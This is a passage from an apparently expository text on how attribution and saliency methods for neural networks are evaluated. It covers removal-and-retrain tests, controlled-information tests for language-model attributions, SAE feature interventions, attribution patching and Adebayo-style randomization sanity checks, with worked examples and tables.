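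These tests correlate attributions with measured changes in the model's output. A high correlation shows that the attributions predict the effects of the removals the tester tried. A high correlation between two attribution maps is much weaker evidence, because it doesn't measure what the model does, and both maps could be wrong in the same way.

Attributions can correlate perfectly with measured effects and still be wrong. Multiplying every attribution by ten doesn't change the correlation. Adding the same constant to every attribution doesn't change it either, because each set contains the same number of features, so every sum rises by the same amount. For example, if three features have independent effects of 2, −1 and −1 on the output, attributions of 5, 2 and 2 get a correlation of 1, even though they show the two features that lower the output as raising it. Ancona and colleagues took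 correlations close to 1 as a sign that the methods had correctly identified evidence against a class. Their deletion curves are better evidence for this, since removing the pixels with negative scores did raise the output.

### When the altered input looks like nothing the model has seen

As mentioned earlier, the altered pictures in all these tests may look like nothing in the training data. If the model's score drops sharply, the cause may be that mismatch rather than the loss of important features.

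Hooker, Erhan and colleagues showed how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They used ResNet-50, a common image classifier, and ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. The network classified 76.68% of unaltered test images correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour. New networks trained from scratch on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered images therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, so lost information could not explain why the original network's accuracy fell so far.

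ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", tests an attribution method by removing the pixels it ranks highest and retraining the network. The tester computes an attribution map for every image in the training and test sets and replaces the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels in each. For each fraction, the tester trains a new network on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. Accuracy should fall faster under a better attribution method as the fraction grows. Random rankings and a simple edge detector, neither of which depends on the network, serve as controls.

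The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random rankings on all three image datasets, at every fraction of features removed. SmoothGrad did no better than random. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better. One squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance.

ROAR requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 ways of estimating importance by training five networks on each of 540 altered datasets, a total of 2,700 training runs. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran the test only on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, because of the computation required.

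Retraining may also favour maps for being smooth. The same 2021 paper found that blurring its own method's maps raised their ROAR results to the level of the best methods. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps in ROAR and a related benchmark, ROAD. One likely reason is that neighbouring pixels resemble each other. When the removed pixels are scattered, a new network can infer them from those that remain, but it can't recover a whole missing patch so easily. This would also help explain why squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad did well, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that these methods tended to remove whole objects.

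### Retraining changes which model the test examines

ROAR measures the accuracy of a retrained network, not the one that produced the maps. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the result is still informative. If accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels very probably carried information that the original network used. If accuracy does not drop, either the removed pixels were useless or the remaining pixels carried the same information.

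Redundant information can cause a serious error in ROAR's scores, as the earlier X-ray example shows. Suppose the original network relies only on the time stamp. A faithful map highlights the stamp, so ROAR removes it. The retrained network learns to use the tissue instead, and its accuracy barely falls, so ROAR gives the faithful map a low score. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that, in general, ROAR mainly indicates how well a method finds the key features of a dataset, whereas a test without retraining measures one particular model.

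The experiment that Hooker and colleagues used to justify retraining has the same ambiguity. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and fitted a linear model. They then removed features in what they considered the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as it would for a good ranking. With retraining, accuracy held until they began removing the informative features. They concluded that retraining had revealed the ranking to be bad.

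But all 16 features shared a common source of noise. A least-squares model gives weight to the uninformative features because they help cancel the noise in the informative ones, much as the disease model in the previous section used age to correct a blood pressure reading. The fall in accuracy without retraining therefore correctly showed that the fitted model depended on those features. Whether the ranking was bad depends on whether "important" means informative about the label or used by the model.

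Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, object to the usual argument for retraining. They say that when a trained model's confidence falls after its input features are replaced, the replacement clearly caused the fall. Training on such inputs might change the response, but it would also produce a different model.

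They still think unnatural inputs are a problem, for another reason. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on inputs unlike anything in training, the model's response depends heavily on arbitrary factors such as its random initial weights. For example, a language model might be trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To remove a word, the tester replaces it with a mask symbol that never appeared in training. Every attribution then depends on the model's response to the mask, which it could not have learned from the data.

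Hase and colleagues propose training the model on incomplete texts as well as full ones. Each training batch includes a second copy of every text, with the same label but only a random 5% to 50% of its words. Because the model that people go on to use has already seen incomplete inputs, a removal test can examine that model and even a single prediction, neither of which ROAR can do. In their experiments with BERT, a language model from 2018, the extra training lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets, but raised it by up to 22.9 points on texts with missing words. The method doesn't help someone who has to explain a model that is already in use and can't retrain it.

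The training also changed the results of removal tests. In one comparison, the team tried many random sets of words for each prediction and kept the set that scored best on the measure being tested. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions about a passage, the best sets had an average comprehensiveness of 55.8 points for ordinary models and 31.6 for the specially trained ones. The ordinary models had seemed easier to explain because it was easier to find removals that pushed their confidence to an extreme.

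This random search also beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, by up to 21.5 points. It uses no knowledge of how the model works, but it can use the measure itself to choose its answer. A method can therefore score well on a removal test by optimising for that test.

The choice of replacement matters a great deal for models without the special training. Hase and colleagues compared five ways to remove random words, using accuracy on the altered texts as a sign of how natural the inputs were to the model. Using the mask symbol and stopping the model from attending to the removed words worked best. On short film reviews, replacing words with vectors of zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than using the mask symbol did.

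### How consistently removal tests rank methods

If a removal test measures something stable, it should rank attribution methods in roughly the same order from one image to the next. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) checked this by treating each image as a rater that ranks the methods, and measuring how well the raters agreed with a statistic from psychological testing.

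The team trained one network to 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and used all 10,000 test images. They compared the absolute gradient, gradient times input, a version of SHAP, and deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation), with an edge detector as a control. They scored each map with AOPC in both removal orders and with the single-pixel correlation, estimated from 100 randomly chosen pixels. They removed pixels by setting them to either the average colour or a random one.

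Krippendorff's alpha, the statistic they used, is 1 if the methods rank in the same order on every image and 0 if the rankings agree no more than expected by chance. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. The table gives alpha for the four attribution methods without the edge detector. The AOPC rows use 100 removal steps.

| Removal test | Average colour | Random colour |
|---|---|---|
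| AOPC, most relevant first | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, least relevant first | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Single-pixel correlation | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Including the edge detector raised the highest value to 0.48, well below 0.65. The tests also gave conflicting results. With average-colour replacement, gradient times input ranked best when the most relevant pixels were removed first and worst when the least relevant were removed first. In the second case, the edge detector, which uses no information about the network, was among the best methods. Across images, the correlation between the single-pixel scores and AOPC with the most relevant pixels removed first ranged from 0.00 to 0.34, depending on the attribution method.

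Tomsett and colleagues suggest two causes for the reversal. First, an edge detector gives low scores to large areas of even colour, and painting these over with the average colour destroys little information. Second, gradient times input and SHAP produce negative as well as positive scores, so the "least relevant" pixels are those scored as evidence against the class. Removing these should raise the network's confidence, but for 59% of the images it was already above 99% and could barely rise.

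A low alpha doesn't prove that a removal test is invalid. If gradient times input were better for frogs and SHAP for ships, even a perfect test would rank them differently from image to image. The study covers one small network and is meant to illustrate that removal tests can be unreliable. Still, it gives a good reason not to choose a method for a particular image by its average score over a dataset.

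### Removal tests for language models

Some recent tests for language models remove words at random, with probabilities set by their attribution scores, instead of always deleting the few highest-scoring words. Each score must lie between 0 and 1. In the sufficiency version, a word with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of staying, and otherwise the tester removes it by setting its embedding to zero. The tester then measures how much the model's probabilities for the next word change. In the comprehensiveness version, the same word has an 80% chance of being removed.

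Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in this design. A method that gives high scores to everything keeps more of the text, so the model's output stays closer to the original. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on film reviews. DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient kept about 20 words on average and scored between 0.087 and 0.089 for sufficiency. Random attributions kept 80 words and scored 0.132, higher than any established method in the comparison.

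Their correction makes every method keep the same expected share of words, $\pi$. It raises each attribution $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each map so that

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

where $m$ is the number of words. For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.09 keep 45% of a two-word text on average. To keep 60%, the tester sets $\alpha$ to 0.5, which turns the scores into 0.9 and 0.3. The order of the words stays the same. The tester repeats this for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and reports the area under the resulting curve.

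After the correction, random attributions came last for sufficiency, averaged over five datasets, on both Llama and a second model, Mistral 7B. For comprehensiveness, random attributions matched or beat three of the seven existing methods on each model. On a dataset of short film reviews, most methods beat random attributions on sufficiency only when more than half the words remained. Huang and Chan can't tell whether this is because the model needs context to do the task at all or because the methods rank the top words in the wrong order.

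They also proposed a new attribution method, which had the best average comprehensiveness score on both models, though on one of them it beat DeepLIFT by only 0.520 to 0.517. They acknowledge that a text with some of its embeddings set to zero is still not a natural input. Controlling the amount of information makes the comparison fairer but does not solve the problem that Hase and colleagues described.

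### Intervening on features inside the network

Researchers can also run removal tests on a network's internal activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a language model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Many of these features respond to a single recognisable theme. Researchers can switch a feature off, or steer the model by turning it up, and then let the model continue from the altered activations.

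*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method for SAE Features* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) used such interventions to check SHAP and other attribution methods. The researchers used an autoencoder with 32,768 features on GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, and trained two small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these features whether a film review was positive. One probe was linear and the other was a small neural network. The attribution methods scored how much each feature mattered to each probe. The researchers then steered 116 of the features, one at a time, and measured the change in the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

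Two rank correlations across the 116 features compared attribution scores with measured effects. The correlation for importance ignored signs and tested whether features with larger attributions had larger effects. The correlation for direction kept the signs, to test whether the scores also showed which way each feature pushed the model.

| Probe and method | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|
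| Linear probe, SHAP | **0.256** | −0.054 |
| Linear probe, raw weights | 0.096 | **0.410** |
| Neural probe, SHAP | **0.279** | −0.157 |
| Neural probe, Integrated Gradients | **0.278** | −0.046 |
| Neural probe, gradient times difference from baseline | 0.197 | −0.031 |

Only the values in bold were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. On the neural probe, the three attribution methods correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80, much higher than their correlations with the measured effects. When the researchers repeated the test on random samples of 20 features, none of the associations was significant after correction.

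The result is less damaging to SHAP than it looks, because the attributions explain the probe while the interventions measure the language model. The probe may rely on a feature that predicts sentiment but has little influence on which word GPT-2 outputs next. In that case, SHAP could describe the probe perfectly and still fail the test. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design because people use such scores to draw conclusions about the language model.

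The directional result also depends on how they averaged the SHAP values. On a linear probe, a feature's SHAP value for one sentence is its weight times the difference between its activation in that sentence and its average activation in a background sample. They averaged these signed values over 2,000 sentences drawn from the same dataset as the background. Positive and negative differences then largely cancel, and the sign of the average depends mostly on chance differences between the two samples. The raw weights involve no such averaging, which probably explains much of the gap between −0.054 and 0.410.

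Whether SHAP passes a test that switches features off depends on whether the test measures the size of a feature's effect (its importance) or its direction, and on whether the SHAP values come from one sentence or are averaged over many. In a test on 100 sentences, the linear probe's directional correlation among features active in a sentence was 0.144 for that sentence's own SHAP values and −0.311 for the averaged ones. For importance, the averaged values did better on the neural probe, with a correlation of 0.371 against 0.077 for the sentence's own values.

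### Attribution patching

Interventions become slow when there are many components to test. In activation patching, a standard technique for studying language models, a researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one detail, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher then copies one internal activation from the first run into the second and measures how far the output moves towards "Paris". Testing 32,768 features this way takes 32,768 runs for each pair of prompts.

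Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once from the gradient. If $a$ is an activation in the second run and $a'$ is its value in the first, the estimate is

$$f(a') - f(a) \approx (a' - a) \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial a}$$

where $f$ is the chosen output of the second run as a function of that activation. The method needs one run on each prompt and one backward pass. The formula is gradient times input with a different baseline, applied inside the network. Unlike most attributions, each score is an estimate of a particular experiment that the researcher could carry out, so there is a definite answer to compare it with.

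The estimate is exact if the output depends linearly on the activation between $a$ and $a'$, but saturation can make it badly wrong. In the earlier example $f = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, patching $x$ from 2 to 0 lowers the output by 1, but the estimate is zero. Xie and Al-Moubayed mention attribution patching as an efficient approximation and warn that methods based on such linear estimates may miss interactions between components. Their correlations don't test attribution patching, because their gradients came from the probes, not from GPT-2's output.

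Gradient times input estimates how setting an input pixel to zero would change a network's score, and the Sensitivity-n experiments give some idea of how the accuracy of that estimate varies between networks. On a small network for handwritten digits, Ancona and colleagues found that gradient times input came closer to the measured effects of single pixels than the other gradient-based methods did. On Inception V3, a much larger image classifier, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting even whether removing pixels would raise or lower the score.

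A researcher can check how well the gradient estimates match the effects of real patches in a particular model by running the real patches for some of the components. The sample needs to include components that the gradient ranked low as well as those it ranked high. Checking only the highest estimates would catch false alarms but miss saturated components, whose estimates are close to zero.

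## The randomization test: does the map change when the model does?

Randomization tests change the model, whereas removal tests change the input. The tester replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, computes a new attribution map for the same input, and measures how similar it is to the original. If the two maps are nearly identical, the original can't have depended much on what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues proposed these tests in 2018, and they became the best-known way of evaluating attribution methods by correlating two maps.

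### Convincing maps without a model

An edge detector highlights the places in an image where brightness changes sharply. It needs no training and involves no classifier, so its output can't explain any classifier's decision. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with attribution maps of the same photographs and found that some methods produced strikingly similar images. They also blanked out everything in a photograph except its edges and computed the maps again. The new maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM looked much like those for the full photograph.

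The edges in a photograph of a bird include the bird's outline, which people would expect a good classifier to use. Someone who sees the outline highlighted in a map may conclude that the network recognises the bird from the right features. Adebayo and colleagues warn that this is confirmation bias, and that looking at a map isn't enough to tell whether it depends on the model. Their tests therefore change the model and check whether the map changes too.

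### How to randomize a network

In cascading randomization, the tester starts at the output layer, replaces its weights with random numbers and computes the map. They then randomize the layer below as well, recompute the map, and continue down to the first layer. For Inception v3 trained on ImageNet, this took 17 steps, most of which randomized a whole block of layers. Adebayo and colleagues drew the new weights from a normal distribution with its tails cut off, and got the same results with a uniform distribution.

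The order matters because the output layer turns the features the network has detected into class scores. Randomizing that layer alone makes the predictions meaningless, even though the layers below it still work. A map that explains the prediction should therefore change at the first step.

Independent randomization replaces the weights of one layer at a time with random values and keeps the trained weights everywhere else. This shows which layers a map depends on, whereas the cascading version shows the combined effect of randomizing several layers.

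The third procedure randomizes the training data. The tester shuffles the labels, so that a picture of a 3 may be labeled 7, and trains a new network until it gets more than 95% of the training examples right. The network can only do this by memorizing arbitrary pairs, and it does no better than chance on new images. If its maps look like those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps don't reflect the relationship between images and labels. This test takes longer than filling a network with random numbers, because it requires training another network, but that network has learned something.

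Adebayo and colleagues ran the label test on MNIST, which contains small images of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing in the same format. They also randomized the weights of small networks trained on these collections. A convolutional network classified 99.2% of the MNIST test images correctly. A fully connected network, in which every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer, classified 98.7%.

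### Four measures of similarity

Two of the measures are Spearman correlations. If $\phi$ is the original map, $\phi'$ is the map after randomization, and $r$ replaces each score with its rank, they are

$$\rho_{\text{signed}} = \text{corr}\big(r(\phi),\, r(\phi')\big), \qquad \rho_{\text{abs}} = \text{corr}\big(r(|\phi|),\, r(|\phi'|)\big)$$

The absolute version ignores whether a feature counted for or against the class. For example, the maps (3, −2, 1) and (−3, 2, −1) have an absolute correlation of 1 and a signed correlation of −1. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), an earlier, shorter paper by the same team, justified rank correlation on the grounds that people mainly use an attribution to see which parts of the input matter most.

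The other two measures compare the maps as pictures. SSIM, the structural similarity index, slides a small window over both maps and compares what it contains. For windows $p$ and $q$,

$$\text{SSIM}(p, q) = \frac{(2\mu_p \mu_q + c_1)(2\sigma_{pq} + c_2)}{(\mu_p^2 + \mu_q^2 + c_1)(\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_q^2 + c_2)}$$

where $\mu$ is the average value in a window, $\sigma^2$ is the variance, $\sigma_{pq}$ is the covariance, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The score for the whole map is the average over all windows, and identical maps score 1. The team used windows of 5 × 5 pixels.

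The last measure compares histograms of gradients, where "gradient" means a change in brightness across the picture, not the derivative of a class score. It divides each map into squares of 16 × 16 pixels, records how much the brightness changes in each direction within each square, and computes the Pearson correlation between the two maps' records. Maps with similar outlines score high. The team used SSIM and this measure only for ImageNet, because both suit natural photographs better than digits on a plain background.

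Adebayo and colleagues compared the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet pictures with random noise to find out what score unrelated maps would get. The average scores were within 0.002 of zero on all four measures. Maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input scored within 0.005 of zero. Two random masks compared with each other scored highest on the histogram measure, at 0.078.

A score of 0.5 is therefore far above what pure noise would produce. But two maps of the same photograph may look alike because both contain its outlines, and comparing the score with noise does not show how much of the similarity comes from this. The next section covers this and other ways the measures can mislead.

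### Which maps changed

Under cascading randomization, the plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. The guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps changed very little as the upper layers lost their trained weights. Guided Grad-CAM gets its fine detail from guided backpropagation.

The results for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input depended on the measure. Absolute rank correlation and the two picture-based measures stayed high, and a person could still make out the bird in the map after several blocks were randomized. But signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found the same pattern for Integrated Gradients on an Inception network, where the Spearman correlation was close to zero after the last layer was randomized and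 stayed there.

The researchers also changed their assessment of the plain gradient. In their earlier paper, they averaged one rank correlation over 200 ImageNet pictures. After an initial drop, the gradient's correlation stayed steady through the middle blocks, and they concluded that attributions in general were insensitive to the weights. In the full paper, written partly to answer concerns raised by Sundararajan and Taly, they list the gradient among the methods that respond to randomization.

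Randomizing one layer at a time gave results similar to the cascading test. On the label test, the gradient and Grad-CAM maps again changed, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM again did badly. The digit was still visible in the maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. This is unavoidable on MNIST because the black background scores zero, like the black ball in the earlier example.

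Some early descriptions of these results overstate them. The first version of the paper claimed that randomizing the weights had no effect on guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues later published a correction. The method ignores the weights of the higher layers, but its map becomes distorted when the lower layers are random. They found that the map from a completely random network still strongly resembled the input image, and they say that the paper's overall findings stand. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) traced the original claim to a bug in the code that kept the maps identical even when the early layers were random.

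### An X-ray example

Adebayo and colleagues also tried guided backpropagation on a medical task. They trained Inception v4 to predict children's ages in months from X-rays, using data from a Radiological Society of North America competition. They then computed one map from the trained network and another from a network with the same architecture but completely random weights. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable.

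A doctor who saw the first map might conclude that the network was estimating age from the right bones. The second map would look just as reassuring, although the network that produced it has learned nothing about bones. This comparison covers only one X-ray. It also uses completely random weights, the case the correction concerns, but Adebayo and colleagues illustrated the correction with an ImageNet photograph, so it is unclear how much difference it makes here.

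### The same method can pass on one network and fail on another

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023), the tests gave different results for different networks. The team applied guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad, to three networks that locate objects in photographs. They rated by eye how much the maps changed when the weights were randomized. All four methods got the same high rating on EfficientDet-D0, but guided backpropagation got a very low rating on Faster R-CNN.

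The first result occurs because guided backpropagation differs from the ordinary gradient only at ReLU units, and EfficientDet-D0 has none. The two methods are therefore the same on that network, so guided backpropagation responds to the weights as the gradient does.

The second result comes partly from a checkerboard pattern that random weights produced in Faster R-CNN's maps. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that SSIM stayed high because the pattern was similar from map to map, even when it shifted across the image. The study used only 15 photographs and subjective ratings, but it gives good reason to repeat the test for each new network. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the choice of images also matters, and a later section covers its objections.

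### Why random convolutions find edges

In their earlier paper, Adebayo and colleagues conjectured that attribution maps depend mainly on the lower layers of a network, and that the architecture of these layers picks out structure in an image even before training. The full paper works this out for the gradient of a very small network. The network slides one filter $w$, a 3 × 3 grid of weights, over a grey image, applies a ReLU at each position, and adds up the results:

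$$f(x) = \sum_{i,j} \text{ReLU}\big((w * x)_{ij}\big)$$

Here $(w * x)_{ij}$ is the filter's output at position $(i, j)$. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 if that output is positive and 0 otherwise. Away from the border of the image, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{u,v} w_{uv} \, a_{i+u,\,j+v}$$

Here $u$ and $v$ each take the values −1, 0 and 1, which covers the nine weights of the filter. The pixel values appear in this formula only through the $a$'s, which indicate where the ReLU is on. In an area of even colour, the filter gives the same output everywhere, so the gradient is also constant there and can vary only near colour changes.

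A single row of pixels is enough to show the effect. In the table, the filter adds twice the left neighbour to each pixel and subtracts twice the right neighbour. The row continues with the same values beyond both ends.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Filter output | 1 | 1 | 1 | −7 | −3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
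| Gradient | 1 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The gradient is 1 on both flat stretches and differs only near the step from dark to bright. The weights determine which edges show up. If its weights were reversed, this filter would miss the step in the table but detect a step from bright to dark. A real network has many filters, so together they will detect most edges even when their weights are random.

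Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in networks with several convolutional layers, but they do not prove it. The derivation can't fully explain why guided backpropagation did so much worse, because it concerns the plain gradient, which changed a great deal on the large networks.

### Guided backpropagation redraws the input

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, found an explanation in the extra condition that guided backpropagation imposes at each ReLU. They analysed a network with one convolutional layer of $N$ filters, followed by a ReLU and a layer that computes the class scores. All the weights are random, with average 0 and standard deviation $c$. Let $y$ be one small patch of the image, $w_n$ the weights of filter $n$, and $V_n$ the weight that connects this filter's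 output at the patch to the class score. The patch's contribution to each map is

$$\text{Gradient:} \quad \sum_{n=1}^{N} V_n \, \mathbf{1}[w_n^\top y > 0] \; w_n$$

$$\text{Guided backpropagation:} \quad \sum_{n=1}^{N} \max(V_n, 0) \, \mathbf{1}[w_n^\top y > 0] \; w_n$$

Both sums include only the filters that respond to the patch, meaning those whose weights point in roughly the same direction as the patch. Suppose a patch has two pixels with values (1, 0), and there are four filters: (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The first two respond, and they add up to (2, 0), which is the patch at twice the brightness. With many random filters, the differences between those that respond cancel in the same way, so their sum is a scaled copy of the patch.

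In guided backpropagation, every filter that remains in the sum has a positive multiplier, so the filters add up to the patch. The average term in the sum approaches

$$\frac{c^2}{2\pi} \, \frac{y}{\lVert y \rVert}$$

as the number of filters grows. In the gradient, $V_n$ is as likely to be negative as positive, so the filters cancel out and leave noise. Nie and colleagues prove that in this random network, guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image, whichever class it is supposed to explain.

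The number of filters this takes depends on the size of the patches. In the experiments, 256 filters of 7 × 7 pixels were enough to produce a recognisable image of a cat from a network with random weights. A fully connected network has to recover the whole image at once, and even with 70,000 neurons it gave a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters. This explains why guided backpropagation's images look so good on convolutional networks in particular.

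Training changes the guided backpropagation map but doesn't make it much more sensitive to the class. Trained filters respond to certain patterns, such as edges, so patches without those patterns drop out of the map. The map becomes a partial copy of the input with much of the background missing, which makes it look even more like an explanation. Nie and colleagues tested this on VGG-16. When they kept the trained weights of the convolutional layers and randomized all the later layers, the map hardly changed. When they randomized only the first convolutional layer, the map became blurry. Both results fit the corrected version of Adebayo and colleagues' finding.

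They also changed a photograph of a panda, too slightly for a person to notice, so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same. For each of 10,000 ImageNet pictures, they compared each method's maps for two randomly chosen classes. The average distance between the two maps was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation.

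### How other methods lose the later layers

Adebayo and colleagues' main experiments covered only one of the basic methods that alter the backward pass. Sixt and colleagues tested several others and found that most of them also fail, including common versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP. One popular version passes back only positive contributions:

$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{\max(a_i w_{ik}, 0)}{\sum_h \max(a_h w_{hk}, 0)} \, R_k$$

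As before, $R$ is relevance, $a$ is activation and $w$ is a weight. Deep Taylor decomposition uses the same rule in most layers. Each layer's step multiplies the relevances by a matrix with no negative entries, so the backward pass multiplies many such matrices together.

Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1. Multiplying any starting relevances by a rank-1 matrix gives the same map, apart from an overall factor. An example with two neurons per layer shows why. Suppose each neuron in a layer passes two thirds of its relevance to one neuron below and one third to the other:

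$$\begin{pmatrix} 2/3 & 1/3 \\ 1/3 & 2/3 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Layers passed | Relevance that starts as (1, 0) | Relevance that starts as (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.33, 0.67) |
| 2 | (0.56, 0.44) | (0.44, 0.56) |
| 3 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) |

The two starting points could stand for "explain the cat" and "explain the dog". After three layers, the results are almost the same, because every step takes an average, which reduces differences. Negative entries can restore those differences. For example, a layer that subtracted each neuron's relevance from the other's would turn the last row into (0.04, −0.04) and (−0.04, 0.04), which point in opposite directions.

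The same thing happens in real networks. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, the LRP rule above gave almost identical maps on VGG-16 for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". Sixt and colleagues compared maps for the correct class with maps for a random class on 200 ImageNet pictures. SSIM was very close to 1 for the methods that lose information in this way, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the rest. Cascading randomization divided the methods into the same two groups. For the first group, SSIM stayed close to 1 on VGG-16 even after some of the convolutional layers had been randomized.

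Randomizing the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of the whole map for deep Taylor decomposition and this LRP rule. Sixt and colleagues therefore compared the original map with both the new map and its negative, and reported the higher SSIM. Using the higher score is reasonable for checking which pixels stand out, but it hides a change from evidence for a class to evidence against it.

Of the methods that modify the backward pass, only DeepLIFT passed. It tracks positive and negative contributions separately but lets each affect the other at every layer. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT failed too. The basic LRP rule, which keeps negative contributions, also avoids the problem. On networks built only from linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling (which keeps the largest value in each small area), it gives the same result as gradient times input.

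Sixt and colleagues suggest two reasons why few people had noticed. Users can easily blame the network when a map looks wrong. Pictures in the standard image collections also usually show one object, so users rarely see that a method gives the same map for different classes. Sixt and colleagues add that the loss may not matter in every application. For example, one group had used LRP to locate signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where the local details detected by the early layers may be enough.

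### Ruling a method out for a task

Adebayo and colleagues meant their tests to rule methods out for particular tasks, and described the work as a step towards better evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods". A method can't help someone debug the model if its maps do not depend on the weights, and it can't explain the relationship between images and labels that the model learned if its maps do not depend on the labels. Such a method may still reveal something about the network's architecture, and the researchers accept its use where that is all the user needs to know.

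The tests are still used, sometimes to support a stronger claim. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied cascading randomization to a new image classifier and compared the maps before and after using absolute rank correlation and Pearson correlation. The similarity was low, which the paper takes as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model actually uses. But the original tests were designed only to detect methods that ignore the model, and a map can depend on the weights and still misrepresent what they do.

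The case against the insensitive methods is clearest for debugging. If a hospital's X-ray network has damaged weights in its last layers, a method that ignores those layers will produce the same map as before, which won't reveal the damage. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) confirmed that methods with a modified backward pass can't diagnose this kind of fault. In the same study, people given attribution maps failed to identify defective models and relied mainly on the models' predictions.

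## How signs, shared zeros and noise distort the correlation

A randomization test reduces two maps of the same input to one similarity score. A shared black background can make this score high even if the maps have nothing else in common, and noise in both maps can make it low even if the method does not depend on the network's weights.

### Black pixels score zero under any weights

In *A Note About*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) disputed the earlier, shorter paper by Adebayo and colleagues, which had reported correlations of nearly 1 between Integrated Gradients maps of handwritten digits before and after randomization. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the three inventors of Integrated Gradients, examined only that method and only MNIST. They argued that the earlier paper had failed to show that attribution methods are untrustworthy, but they did not try to show that the methods are trustworthy.

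Adebayo and colleagues used a black baseline, so every black pixel scored zero regardless of the model's weights. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. They also took absolute values, which made zero the lowest possible score. The black pixels therefore tied for last place in both maps, which counts as agreement in a Spearman correlation.

Sundararajan and Taly simulated the effect of shared zeros. They drew two vectors of 784 random positive numbers, one for each pixel in an MNIST image, and set the same positions to zero in both. With half the positions at zero, the correlation was already above 0.8.

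They gave no formula, but a short calculation produces one. Suppose a fraction $k$ of the pixels is zero in both maps, and the remaining scores are positive and independent. Divide each rank by the number of pixels, so that ranks run from 0 to 1. The zeros share the average rank $k/2$. The other pixels spread evenly from $k$ to 1, with an average of $(1+k)/2$. The two averages are always one half apart, which contributes $k(1-k)/4$ both to the covariance between the maps' ranks and to the variance within each map. The spread among the non-zero pixels adds $(1-k)^3/12$ to the variance but nothing to the covariance, because their order in one map is unrelated to their order in the other. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives

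$$\rho = \frac{k(1-k)/4}{k(1-k)/4 + (1-k)^3/12} = \frac{3k}{3k + (1-k)^2}$$

The same calculation works if the non-zero pixels have exactly opposite orders in the two maps, which is the greatest disagreement possible.

| Share of pixels at zero in both maps | Correlation if the other pixels are unrelated | Correlation if the other pixels have opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | −1 |
| 20% | 0.48 | −0.03 |
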